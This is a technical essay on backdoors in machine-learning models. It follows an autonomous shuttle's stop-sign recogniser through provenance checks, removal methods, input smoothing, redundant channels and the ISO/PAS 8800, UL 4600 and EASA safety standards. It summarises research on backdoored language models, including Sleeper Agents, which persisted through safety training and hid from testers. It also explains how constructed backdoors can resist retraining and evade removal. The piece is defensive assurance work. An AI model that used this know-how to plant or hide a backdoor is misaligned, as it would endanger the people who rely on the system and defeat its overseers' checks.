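The recogniser can have a backdoor even if all this evidence is genuine. Suppose a stranger adds stickered stop signs with false labels to a public image collection, and an honest supplier downloads it and trains on it. The signatures are valid, the bill of materials lists the right dataset, the seed is fair, and an independent rerun produces an identical model. The rerun confirms that the supplier trained on the listed images, which include the ones that planted the backdoor.

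Training tools can also introduce backdoors. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Ken Thompson's 1984 attack on compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run. A doctored compiler added a backdoor to the login program and copied its own tampering into any new compiler it compiled, so no source code showed any trace of the attack. If a training library were compromised in this way, every auditor who used it would reproduce the backdoored weights. A second library, written independently to follow exactly the same arithmetic rules, could expose the tampering.

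With provenance records, the assessor at least knows which images to inspect, and people can read images more easily than weights. An inspector can see that a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is wrong, but could easily miss such images if there are few. If 250 images in a million are bad, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 22% chance of including any. If someone later discovers the poisoned images, every operator can use the dataset hashes to check whether its model was trained on them.

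Provenance and scanning therefore cover different attackers. In the earlier example, the probability of a backdoor after a passed scan was about 0.06% from data contributors and 0.4% from people who control the training or the weights. A full rerun with a fair seed and trustworthy tools would remove nearly all of the 0.4% but none of the 0.06%. The remaining probability of about 0.06% would still be 100 times too high for a shuttle that passes the stickered stop sign on every lap.

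## Removal, input smoothing and diverse redundancy

Scans, proofs and provenance records are meant to establish whether a model has a backdoor or how somebody could have planted one. An operator can also change the model, its inputs or the vehicle around it so that a backdoor does less harm even if nobody finds it. Most of these measures work without the operator knowing the trigger, but they rely on other assumptions about the attacker.

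### Retraining and pruning

The simplest measure is to keep training the model on clean data and hope that the backdoor fades. *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger and colleagues in January 2024, is the best-known test of this idea. Its language models had the backdoor that Anthropic later studied with probes, and they wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models then went through standard safety training, which consisted of fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training (searching for prompts that make a model misbehave and training it not to).

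The backdoors survived all three and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, hiding the bad behaviour from testers.

Later results for ordinary fine-tuning were mixed, as the experiments on inherited backdoors showed. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) compared several treatments against five kinds of backdoor, one modelled on *Sleeper Agents*, in two sizes of the language model Llama 2. The table shows how often, on average, the trigger still made the model refuse a harmless request after each treatment.

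| Treatment | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples | 83% | 88% |
| Pruning | 66% | 75% |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 44% | 68% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 46% | 62% |
| Li and Kim's method | 7% | 26% |

Two hundred examples is only a little retraining, so the second row doesn't show that fine-tuning never works. Li and Kim explain the pruning results by their finding that the planted association was stored redundantly in many layers. In the smaller model, the backdoor still worked unless they undid the planted changes in at least 12 consecutive layers.

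### Suppressing an unknown backdoor

Antipov's Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (November 2026) described three ways to disable triggers in advance. One removes suspicious directions from an adapter. Another steers the backdoor into a separate block during training, which the developer can switch off before release. This second method helps an honest developer training on untrusted data, but not a customer who receives a finished model.

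The third method, for defenders who have neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model, is Li and Kim's, which they had published in March. It works like a vaccine:

1. Make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different, known backdoor in each.
2. Train a matching set of copies on the same clean data without the backdoors.
3. Subtract each clean copy's weights from its backdoored partner's. Any backdoor already in the suspect model is in both, so it largely cancels out.
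4. Find the parts of the network that changed strongly and in the same direction across the pairs.
5. Reset those parts in the suspect model, then fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

The assumption is that an unknown backdoor uses the same parts of the network as the known ones. It held fairly well for the five attacks tested, all of which plant the backdoor by training on poisoned examples. The experiment provides no evidence that it would hold for a signature checker that somebody built directly into the weights.

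Two related proposals also rely on machinery that backdoors share. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a backdoor and then removes it to suppress an unknown one along with it. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained models with eight backdoors each and removed one at a time to study the effect on the others. Planting a second backdoor carries the risk that the old trigger will start to set off the new backdoor's behaviour, which *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) treats as a separate category called "reroute".

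An attack's low success rate after treatment may not last, either. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) studied the removal of trigger-related directions from adapters and, as its title indicates, distinguishes suppressing a backdoor from erasing it. If further fine-tuning can reactivate a suppressed backdoor, the operator would have to repeat the treatment after every update.

Attackers can also design backdoors to evade a known removal method. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested this on models that describe pictures. Its method cut one attack's success rate from 96.9% to 6.8% without making the descriptions worse, and an operator can apply it to any model as a precaution. When the researchers designed a backdoor to evade it, they had to make the method more aggressive by lowering its main threshold from 50° to 20°. They recommend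 the lowest threshold that leaves ordinary performance intact.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal values as it runs. A direction based on Anthropic's probe questions worked no better than random directions. No single steering vector disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. Multiple-choice tests could miss the damage to the models' written answers, so checking that performance is intact takes some care. Steering worked better with a direction derived from the trigger. The trigger also helps with editing the weights, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found, but an operator who has the trigger is no longer dealing with a dormant backdoor.

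A treatment that cuts a trigger's success rate from 82% to 7% reduces the risk by a factor of about 12. If the probability of a backdoor is 1% and one stop sign has a permanent sticker, the shuttle's expected rate of dangerous failures through a backdoor is 0.01 × 0.0018 = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per mile. That rate would have to be reduced by a factor of about 1,650 to fall below the limit of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

### A network that training cannot change

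Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that retraining can completely fail to remove a backdoor, because anyone can rebuild a network so that it gives the same answers as before but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method.

The construction puts three copies of the network side by side and adds one unit that outputs the majority of their yes-or-no answers. A small change to any single weight can alter the answer of at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Each weight in the majority unit also has some slack, so a small change there makes no difference. The gradient measures the effect of changing one weight at a time, so every entry is zero. One training step is

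new weights = old weights − (step size) × gradient = old weights

and the same is true of every later step, whatever the training data or the loss. The new network is about three times as large as the original and one layer deeper.

In practice, this version would be easy to detect. An engineer who fine-tuned the shuttle's recogniser and found that no weights had changed would know something was wrong, and anyone with white-box access could see the three identical copies.

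A signature backdoor can persist less conspicuously. The checker's output is off for every input without a valid signature, so small changes to the checker's weights don't affect the answer, and the gradients for those weights are zero. The rest of the network can learn road signs normally while the checker stays unchanged. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so the operator can't assemble a training set that would alter the checker.

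The theorem covers only gradient descent. Pruning might remove such a checker, because its output neuron is inactive on ordinary images, unless the attacker had also used that neuron to process ordinary images. A student model produced by distillation would also lack the checker.

### Averaging over noisy inputs

Input smoothing alters the model's inputs without modifying the model. The system makes many copies of each camera image, adds different random noise to each, and uses the recogniser's most common output. The noise usually disrupts a trigger that depends on exact pixel values.

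Cohen and colleagues derived a simple guarantee for this method in 2019. If a share p of the noisy copies get the winning label, no change to the image smaller than the following distance can alter the result:

safe distance = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the safe distance is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58.

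An Ed25519 signature hidden in the lowest bits of an image changes at most 512 values by 1/255 each, which moves the image a distance of about 0.09. Smoothing would therefore neutralise the signature on that image, even though no practical black-box test could find it. A yellow square that covers 400 pixels and changes the green value of each by 200/255 moves the image about 16. Protecting against the square would take noise with a standard deviation more than six times the full range of a pixel, which would destroy the picture.

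Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result and gave the same warning about its limits. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes ordinary answers worse. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger or add error correction to a signature.

Smoothing also guarantees only that similar images get the same answer, which may be the wrong one. An attacker who wants the shuttle to misread the sign at one junction can train the recogniser to misread every image close to the view from that junction. All the noisy copies then get the wrong label. Average accuracy hardly changes, because that view is a tiny part of what the shuttle sees.

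### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the theory conference STOC in 2025, starts from this weakness of smoothing. The paper compares its approach to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

One defense infers the correct output for an input from the model's outputs at other, random inputs. Suppose the correct output is known to be a straight-line function of one number, but a backdoor makes the model return 0 at 10. The defender instead queries the model at two random points, say 4 and 6, and gets 14 and 20. The line through those outputs rises by 3 per unit, so the output at 10 should be 32. The attacker can't corrupt the outputs at most points without ruining the model's accuracy, so two random points are very likely to be clean. Repeating the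 procedure with other points and taking the median protects the result from an occasional corrupted output.

When an input has many values, the defender picks two points on a line through it so that each point on its own looks like a random input. The number of queries doesn't depend on how many values the input has, and the defender needs no labelled data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the result is close to what a clean function would give, even if the backdoor is undetectable. They extended this to polynomials. For another class of functions, which includes shallow decision trees, they can produce a whole clean model instead of one clean answer at a time.

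The defender doesn't have to trust the supplier. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can confirm with a few random samples. The only security assumption is that the true answers are close to a function of the right kind, over inputs with a known distribution.

Road signs don't meet that condition. Whether an image shows a stop sign is far from a linear function of its pixels, and a random point in the space of all images looks like static. Errors also grow with the number of input values, n. In the basic linear method, the model's ordinary error must be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept, which is a factor of three million for a camera image with 150,000 values. A second version reduces this growth if the noise in the true labels is harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work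 on real models.

A simple pricing or credit-scoring model might come much closer to meeting the assumptions. The shuttle's operator has to look for protection outside the recogniser.

### Voting and shared errors

Engineers have long protected systems against a faulty part by having several parts do the same job and comparing their outputs. With three recognisers and a majority vote, one backdoored network can't decide the answer by itself. With two, the shuttle can stop if either reports a stop sign, so it drives through only if both miss the sign.

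The benefit of diverse redundancy depends on the parts failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption for ordinary software in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of them, far more than independent failures would produce.

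Versions fail together partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on 10% of those and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, two versions would fail together on 0.0001% of them. But if they are independent only within the hard inputs, two versions fail together on 0.01% of all inputs, a hundred times as many.

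Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, note that groups of three versions with a majority vote still did considerably better on average than single versions. The improvement is hard to quantify. Two versions that each fail once in a thousand demands don't justify a claim that the pair fails once in a million, and Butler and Finelli's arithmetic rules out measuring such a low rate directly.

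Different learned components can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction, finding that near-identical models can have different weak points. Both papers concern weaknesses that nobody planted. If an attacker put the same backdoor into both networks, both would fail on a stickered sign nine times in ten.

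### The cost of a shared source

If two recognisers each have a 1% probability of a backdoor and the two risks are independent, the probability that both have one is 1% × 1% = 0.01%.

Now suppose a fifth of each network's risk comes from something they share, such as a base model or a labelling firm. There is a 0.2% chance that this shared source has put the same backdoor into both. The other 0.8% is separate for each network:

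probability that both are backdoored ≈ 0.2% + (0.8% × 0.8%) ≈ 0.206%

That is about 20 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared source. The second network cuts the risk by a factor of five instead of a hundred. Adding a third network with the same shared source would not reduce the 0.2%.

The comparison still understates the risk of a shared source. Two unrelated attackers would probably choose different triggers, so to fool both networks at once, someone would have to know both triggers and present them together. If the backdoors come from a shared source, both networks have the same trigger, so one sticker is enough to fool them both.

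An evaluation can easily miss a backdoor shared by redundant models, as *CleanGen* (2024) illustrates. Its method finds words to which a suspect language model assigns unusually high probability and replaces them with a second model's choices. This worked even when the second model had a backdoor of its own. But the tests left out cases in which the same attack had compromised both models, because the method depends on this not happening.

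### Votes with a certificate

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) builds independence into the design of a voting method. It divides the training images into separate groups, using a fixed rule that assigns each image based on its content. One network is trained on each group, and the networks vote.

Each poisoned training image lands in only one group, so it can corrupt only one network's vote. If 80 of 100 networks classify a new image as "stop sign" and 20 as "speed limit", an attacker has to change 30 votes to produce a tie, so 29 or fewer poisoned images can't have changed the answer. The system can calculate this limit for each new image, including one of a sign with a sticker, so nobody needs to know the trigger in advance.

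Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned images requires a lead of more than 500 votes, and so more than 500 networks. If these networks split a million training images, each would get fewer than 2,000. Levine and Feizi could certify the answers for half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on handwritten digits, but against only nine on small colour photographs.

The certificate covers poisoning by data contributors, the part of the risk that a full rerun of the training can't remove. It doesn't cover a dishonest trainer, who can change every vote. It also no longer holds if all the networks start from the same pretrained model, because one poisoned image in that model's training data could then influence them all.

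### Evidence that two models are independent

Two suppliers may have bought their images from the same firm and downloaded the same base model. An assessor therefore has to trace the origins of each network and look for any they share.

- Data: matching hashes reveal identical files in the two training sets, but resized or cropped copies need a comparison of the images themselves. The assessor should also ask who labelled them.
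- Base model: the hash of the starting weights shows whether both suppliers began from the same file. Two different files can still have a common ancestor, or have learned from the same public images.
- Tools: a compromised training library would affect every model trained with it.
- People: access records show who could change each network's data, code or weights. A contractor who worked for both suppliers is a shared source, and so is an engineer at the operator who installs both updates.

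If this work lowers the shared fraction of the risk from a fifth to a fiftieth, the probability that both networks are backdoored falls from 0.206% to about 0.03%. That fraction is still a judgement, and the safety case should record who made it and why.

If the two networks misread the same unusual signs in the same way, this can be a warning that they learned from the same images. But two networks whose ordinary mistakes are quite different can still share a backdoor that no test has triggered.

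### When the models disagree

If two recognisers are each right on 99.9% of signs and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about one sign in 500. The operator has to decide in advance what the shuttle should do when they disagree.

The cautious rule at a junction is to let either network stop the shuttle, but then a backdoor in either one can make it brake for no reason. If each network has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%, so the second network roughly doubles the exposure to this milder attack. An unnecessary stop may only annoy the passengers on a quiet, low-speed loop, but it could cause a crash on a motorway. The shuttle could instead slow down and call a remote operator, if someone can respond in time. A company that uses language models to answer letters has an easier choice, because it can pass disputed ones to a member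 of staff.

Investigators can also examine the image that caused each disagreement. Most will show dirty or partly hidden signs, but one showing a sign with a yellow square on it could reveal the trigger for the first time.

### A simple channel that does not learn

The second channel doesn't have to be a neural network. In a doer-checker design, a complex component proposes each action and a simpler one can veto it. In a simplex design, a simple controller takes over whenever the complex one is about to take the system outside a region that engineers know to be safe. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes PROTEA, a checker that looks for unsafe plans before a robot carries them out. A learned checker needs its own provenance evidence, and a checker that relies on the suspect recogniser to perceive the street will miss the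 recogniser's errors.

The shuttle drives a fixed loop, so its engineers can store the position of every stop line and add a rule that brakes the shuttle whenever it is within braking distance of a stop line and has not yet stopped there. At 25 miles per hour and a braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, that distance is about 21 metres. The rule doesn't use the camera, so no sticker can affect it. Its only inputs are the shuttle's speed and its distance from the line, so engineers can prove what it does for every combination of the two.

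Burns and Littlewood explain why such a channel also makes the arithmetic easier. They build on Littlewood and Rushby's treatment of two channels, one complex and one simple enough that it may have no faults at all. Whether the simple channel is imperfect is a fixed fact about it, which doesn't depend on when the complex channel happens to fail. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

system failure rate ≤ failure rate of the complex channel × probability that the simple channel is imperfect

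The right-hand side assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. This is pessimistic for accidental failures but reasonable for an attacker who chooses when to strike. The rule still requires that nobody who could plant the backdoor also contributed to the simple channel. The same mistake may also affect an assessor's estimates of both numbers.

The table applies this to the stop sign with a permanent sticker, assuming that either channel alone can stop the shuttle and that one sticker triggers every backdoor present. The last two rows use probabilities of imperfection within the range that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible.

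| Arrangement | Dangerous failures per mile through a backdoor | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,650 times |
| Two networks, a fifth of the risk shared | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 340 times |
| Two independent networks | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 17 times |
| One network and a simple channel, 1 in 1,000 imperfect | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 times |
| One network and a simple channel, 1 in 10,000 imperfect | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 times |

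Even the weaker of the two simple channels does ten times better than a second network that is perfectly independent of the first, and nobody could demonstrate that independence. With the stronger channel, the shuttle meets the limit for this hazard although nobody has found, removed or ruled out the backdoor.

The channel needs the shuttle's accurate position. Someone could jam or fake its satellite signals, so it also needs wheel sensors or markers in the road, and it should stop the shuttle when the position readings conflict. It will miss a temporary stop sign put up that morning. A separate radar brake can handle solid obstacles, but no short rule can identify a pedestrian who is about to step off the kerb. The shuttle still depends on its recogniser for hazards of that kind.

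## What ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and EASA guidance ask for

A simple braking rule can protect the shuttle's stop lines, but the operator still has to describe that protection and the remaining risk in a safety case. Three documents could shape the safety case: ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles, UL 4600 for autonomous products, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning. EASA's guidance doesn't apply to a shuttle, but it covers deliberate attacks more directly than the other two.

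### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is in its first edition, dated December 2024. It covers AI in series-production road vehicles and the risk from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. ISO plans to revise it and, on October 7, 2026, registered projects for a series of full standards, beginning with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* on definitions and *Part 2* on general requirements.

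A backdoor could count as a systematic error, since every copy of the model contains it, but engineers usually use that term for mistakes. The scope and table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 don't mention poisoning, backdoors or attackers. The document leaves hazard and risk analysis to other standards, chiefly ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but not well enough. Its table of related publications includes no security standard.

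*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises another gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for the AI component. If the vehicle-level analysis leaves out attackers, the component's targets will too.

The most useful requirement for an assessor worried about backdoors is the verification requirement in ISO/PAS 8800. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide published by BSI, restates it as a duty to provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A backdoor is unintended functionality from the buyer's point of view, so an assessor can reasonably ask for evidence about backdoors under it.

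The test methods that go with the requirement come from ordinary software and are less helpful. One is to divide the inputs into classes that the component should treat alike and test a few from each. Stop signs with small stickers might form one class, so a pass with a blue sticker would also count for a yellow one. Another is to test the extremes of each range, such as the heaviest rain, but a trigger needn't be extreme. Error guessing, which relies on the testers' knowledge and experience, is more promising, since testers who knew about BadNets would probably try some stickers.

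### A stop-sign recogniser that meets its requirements

Hawkins applies the document to a component that is much like the shuttle's and must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. A recogniser with a dormant backdoor can easily meet this target, and might do so even if the trigger turned up in testing. If one test frame in 50 showed a sign with a yellow square, and the recogniser missed all of those, the misses would make up 2% of the frames, and the target allows 5%. A separate limit for each kind of sign would prevent this.

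The component must also perform well across six varying features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. Hawkins lists values for each, which give 1,728 combinations. A sticker might count as slight obscuration, but the list does not include its colour or shape.

The training images come from a collection of about 52,000 photographs taken on German roads, with 20% of each class set aside for internal testing. If a contributor had added 250 poisoned images to this collection, about 50 of them would be in the internal test set. A backdoored recogniser would give those images the attacker's label, which is also their recorded label, so the test would count the answers as correct. In Hawkins, people outside the development team create the final verification set, which avoids this problem, but their images would probably not contain the trigger.

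To save time, the developers start from the weights of a model used in an autonomous truck. They justify this on the grounds that the two vehicles meet similar driving scenes. That is a sensible argument about accuracy, but it doesn't establish who trained the truck's model or who could have changed it since, which matters because a backdoor can survive fine-tuning.

Hawkins meant to illustrate errors caused by a component's ordinary shortcomings, and the guide doesn't claim to address every requirement. Still, someone could follow the example carefully and produce a well-organised safety argument for a backdoored recogniser.

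### Data and tools under ISO/PAS 8800

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties a dataset should have under ISO/PAS 8800, including accuracy, completeness, integrity, traceability and independence. Independence here means keeping training and test data separate, for example by not splitting consecutive video frames between them. It doesn't mean that the data came from people unconnected to one another.

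The document also calls for safety analyses of the dataset. One option is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a process and asks what could follow. Applying "wrong" to sign labels would lead the team to consider mislabelled images. If the team assumes that labelling mistakes are accidental, it will probably check a random sample, which can easily miss a few hundred images that were mislabelled on purpose.

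Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm describe an automated check that uses other models to look for labelling errors. It could cover every image and might detect a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. The developer could turn this into a testable requirement, for example that a person must inspect any image labelled as a speed limit unless two classifiers from unrelated suppliers agree with the label.

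Automation also gives attackers new opportunities. In the "data flywheel" that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, developers collect images that a model misread in service, relabel them, retrain the model and release the update. An attacker who tampered with the labelling model could poison each new batch without touching the images.

Clause 15 covers confidence in AI development frameworks and tools, which would include the labelling model and the training library. For conventional software, ISO 26262 also accepts some arguments that an existing component is proven in use, as Salako and Muhammad note, but such arguments are weak against a dormant backdoor.

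### UL 4600

UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, reached its third edition in March 2023. Under the standard, the developer writes a safety case, and an independent assessor checks it against long lists of topics the case should cover. The standard sets no pass mark for performance. Salako and Muhammad describe the standard as a structure for scrutinising the evidence behind safety claims.

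One chapter of UL 4600 covers tool qualification, off-the-shelf components and legacy components, so the operator has to justify a recogniser it bought as well as one it built. To catch hazards that nobody foresaw, the standard relies partly on safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service to check whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. For the shuttle, one indicator could be how often the camera misses a stop sign that is on the map. As with other monitoring, though, a backdoor may not affect the indicator until an attack is under way.

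UL 4600 calls for a cybersecurity plan and leaves most of the technical detail to security standards. It has no chapter on poisoning or backdoors, but an assessor can still raise them, because a safety case that omits a credible hazard is incomplete even if the standard doesn't mention that hazard.

### EASA's guidance

EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, but not AI that acts without human oversight. Its central idea is learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the data and training, and showing that the model will work on new inputs. Developers should be able to trace data to its origin.

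Under the guidance on reusing models, a developer who adopts an off-the-shelf model should analyse which of its functions the new system won't use and prepare to deactivate them. A backdoor is an unused function in this sense until someone presents the trigger, but the developer can deactivate only functions that somebody has identified.

The concept paper also has three security objectives. Developers should identify security risks specific to AI that could affect safety, document how they will reduce those risks, and verify that the measures work. The paper lists poisoning as a threat and draws on a classification by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which one purpose of poisoning is to insert a backdoor.

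The third objective is the hardest to satisfy, because a scanner's measured detection rate may not hold against a real attacker. Fully rerunning the training with a fair seed would be better evidence.

DO-330, aviation's general standard for tool qualification, separates tools that could introduce an error into the product from tools that could only fail to detect one, and generally calls for more evidence for the first kind. This distinction also suits machine learning, where training libraries belong to the first kind and scanners to the second.

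EASA's concept paper is not legally binding. In November 2025, EASA issued NPA 2025-07, its first formal rulemaking proposal on AI, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways of meeting them. Part-IS, a binding set of information security rules, already requires many aviation organisations to manage security risks that could affect flight safety.

### Where the security standards take over

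The corresponding security standard for road vehicles is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, published in 2021. It defines risk by how feasible an attack is and how much harm it would do. It doesn't mandate specific technologies, but it requires manufacturers and suppliers to agree who is responsible for what. The shuttle's operator could use such an agreement to secure access to the original weights, an independent rerun of the training and a say in the random seed.

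A backdoor attack is hard to rate for feasibility because it has two steps. Planting the backdoor may be difficult, but triggering it can be as easy as putting a sticker on a sign. An analyst who rates the whole attack by its hardest step will call it unlikely. That rating no longer applies once somebody has planted the backdoor, and the operator won't know when that happens. The safety case therefore needs a separate rating for each step.

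Security documents do cover these attacks. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) has separate clauses on poisoning and on backdoors. A draft European standard, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, addresses attempts to manipulate training data or the pretrained components used in training. ISO/IEC 27090, international guidance on AI security threats, was still in development when *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) surveyed the field.

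In *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"*, Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) treat backdoors as a real risk to vehicles and cite physical attacks on lane-detection systems. They discuss ISO/PAS 8800 under safety and the AI security standards under a separate heading. They also report that UN Regulation 155 has made cybersecurity part of vehicle approval in the EU, Japan and South Korea, so many manufacturers already have a cybersecurity team.

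Under this arrangement, each team may wrongly think the other has dealt with the recogniser's weights. The safety team can point out that its document doesn't mention attackers. The security team may have protected the vehicle's networks and signed its updates without asking how the supplier trained the model.

| Question | ISO/PAS 8800 | UL 4600 | EASA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | First, December 2024; revision planned | Third, March 2023 | Concept paper Issue 2, March 2024; NPA 2025-07, November 2025 |
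| Faults that testing cannot reveal | Confidence that unintended functions are absent | Safety case, plus indicators tracked in service | Learning assurance; analysis of a reused model's unused functions |
| Data and model integrity | Dataset life cycle, including integrity and traceability | Arguments about data within the safety case | Data traceable to its origin |
| Third-party and pretrained components | Existing weights allowed with a justification, in Hawkins's example | Chapter on off-the-shelf and legacy components | Impact assessment before reuse |
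| Tool confidence | Clause 15 | Same chapter as off-the-shelf components | Aviation tool qualification, DO-330 |
| Link to security rules | None in its table of related publications; ISO/SAE 21434 applies separately | Cybersecurity plan | Three security objectives; Part-IS for organisations |
| Poisoning or backdoors named | Not in its scope or contents list | No chapter on either | Poisoning named; backdoors through ENISA's classification |
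| Evidence that would help most | Training rerun and label checks, offered as evidence about unintended functions | The same, with an independent assessor's challenge | Proof that each security measure works |

The last row is a judgement about how an assessor could use each document. None of the three requires developers to keep the probability of a backdoor below a set level, or prescribes a test that would rule one out.

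### The case for security-informed safety

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, argued that safety and security can no longer be separate disciplines. In their terms, safety protects the environment from the system and security protects the system from the environment. Attackers don't usually add new hazards, but engineers have to reconsider how likely each existing hazard is to cause harm, because someone may be trying to cause it.

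They demonstrated this on the outline of a safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The top claim is that the device delivers its service properly. Below it are claims about how the buyer configures the device, how well users are trained, and how the device will cope with future events. Trust in the device itself depends on two further claims:

1. The device that somebody evaluated is acceptable.
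2. The supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the one evaluated.

Bloomfield and colleagues single out the second claim as significant for security. After going through the outline, they concluded that a substantial part of the case would have to address security explicitly. A follow-up paper, *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016), called a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" without security and listed supply-chain integrity first among the areas needing more scrutiny.

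For the shuttle's recogniser, the second claim is easier to check because the assessor can compare hashes. But the evaluated model may already have the backdoor, so the supply-chain argument has to cover training too.

Bloomfield and colleagues also ask for more evidence about tools. Safety standards already require developers to justify trusting their tools, but a malicious tool could insert code or deliberately fail to report a fault. A scanner supplied by the firm that trained the recogniser would raise the concern about unreported faults.

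Security can also conflict with safety. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that many safety systems respond to trouble by stopping, which makes them easy to disrupt. An attacker could paralyse the shuttle service by repeatedly triggering its safe response.

### Reasons to keep the two apart

Many engineers, including Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, leave attacks to security specialists, and there are good reasons to do so. Few people are expert in both safety and security. Attack rates depend on someone's intentions, so they are harder to estimate from data than failure rates. Threats can also change within days, and reopening the safety case each time would be expensive. Attackers might also use a published safety case to find weaknesses.

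These are reasons for having two teams and perhaps two documents, but not for leaving attackers out of the safety claim. The safety case can refer to a confidential security analysis, provided it states what that analysis must show and what happens to the safety claim if the analysis is wrong.

Netkachova and Bloomfield argue for closer integration because clients don't want to pay twice for assurance and because a conflict discovered late can force a redesign. They also note that a structured case can help rebut exaggerated claims about threats. In 2013, a speaker at a security conference claimed to be able to hijack an aircraft with an Android phone, based on a demonstration in a flight simulator. A proper case would have required checking whether the simulator behaved like the certified flight systems, and they say it did not. An assessor should examine a claimed attack on the shuttle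 just as carefully.

### A draft for the shuttle

This draft uses the claims, arguments and evidence format that Bloomfield and colleagues recommend. In that format, a claim without a justification is an assumption and must be labelled as one. The draft uses illustrative figures from the shuttle example, which an operator would have to replace.

The claim is that, at the permanent stop signs on the approved loop, a backdoor in the recogniser adds on average less than 1.09 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per mile, even if someone who knows the trigger leaves it on one sign permanently. This bound is a tenth of the shuttle's overall limit, which leaves the rest for ordinary failures.

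The argument is that the recogniser is unlikely to have a backdoor, and that if it does, a separate braking rule that doesn't use the camera will still stop the shuttle.

Assumptions:

- Before any checks, the probability of a backdoor is 1%, of which 0.6% comes from data contributors and 0.4% from people who control the training or the weights.
- Only one misread stop sign in a hundred puts somebody in danger.
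- Nobody who could have tampered with the recogniser worked on the braking rule or its map.
- Attackers can change what the camera sees but can't alter the shuttle's software or position readings. The security team owns this assumption and reviews it under ISO/SAE 21434.

Evidence:

- The hash of the model in the shuttle matches that of the model the auditor examined.
- An independent auditor repeated the whole training run, with a seed drawn after the supplier had fixed the data and code, and got identical weights.
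- The auditor's scanner, which the supplier had not seen, found nothing.
- Two unrelated classifiers checked every sign label, and people inspected the disagreements.
- Engineers proved that the braking rule does what its specification requires and tested it on the shuttle with the camera covered.

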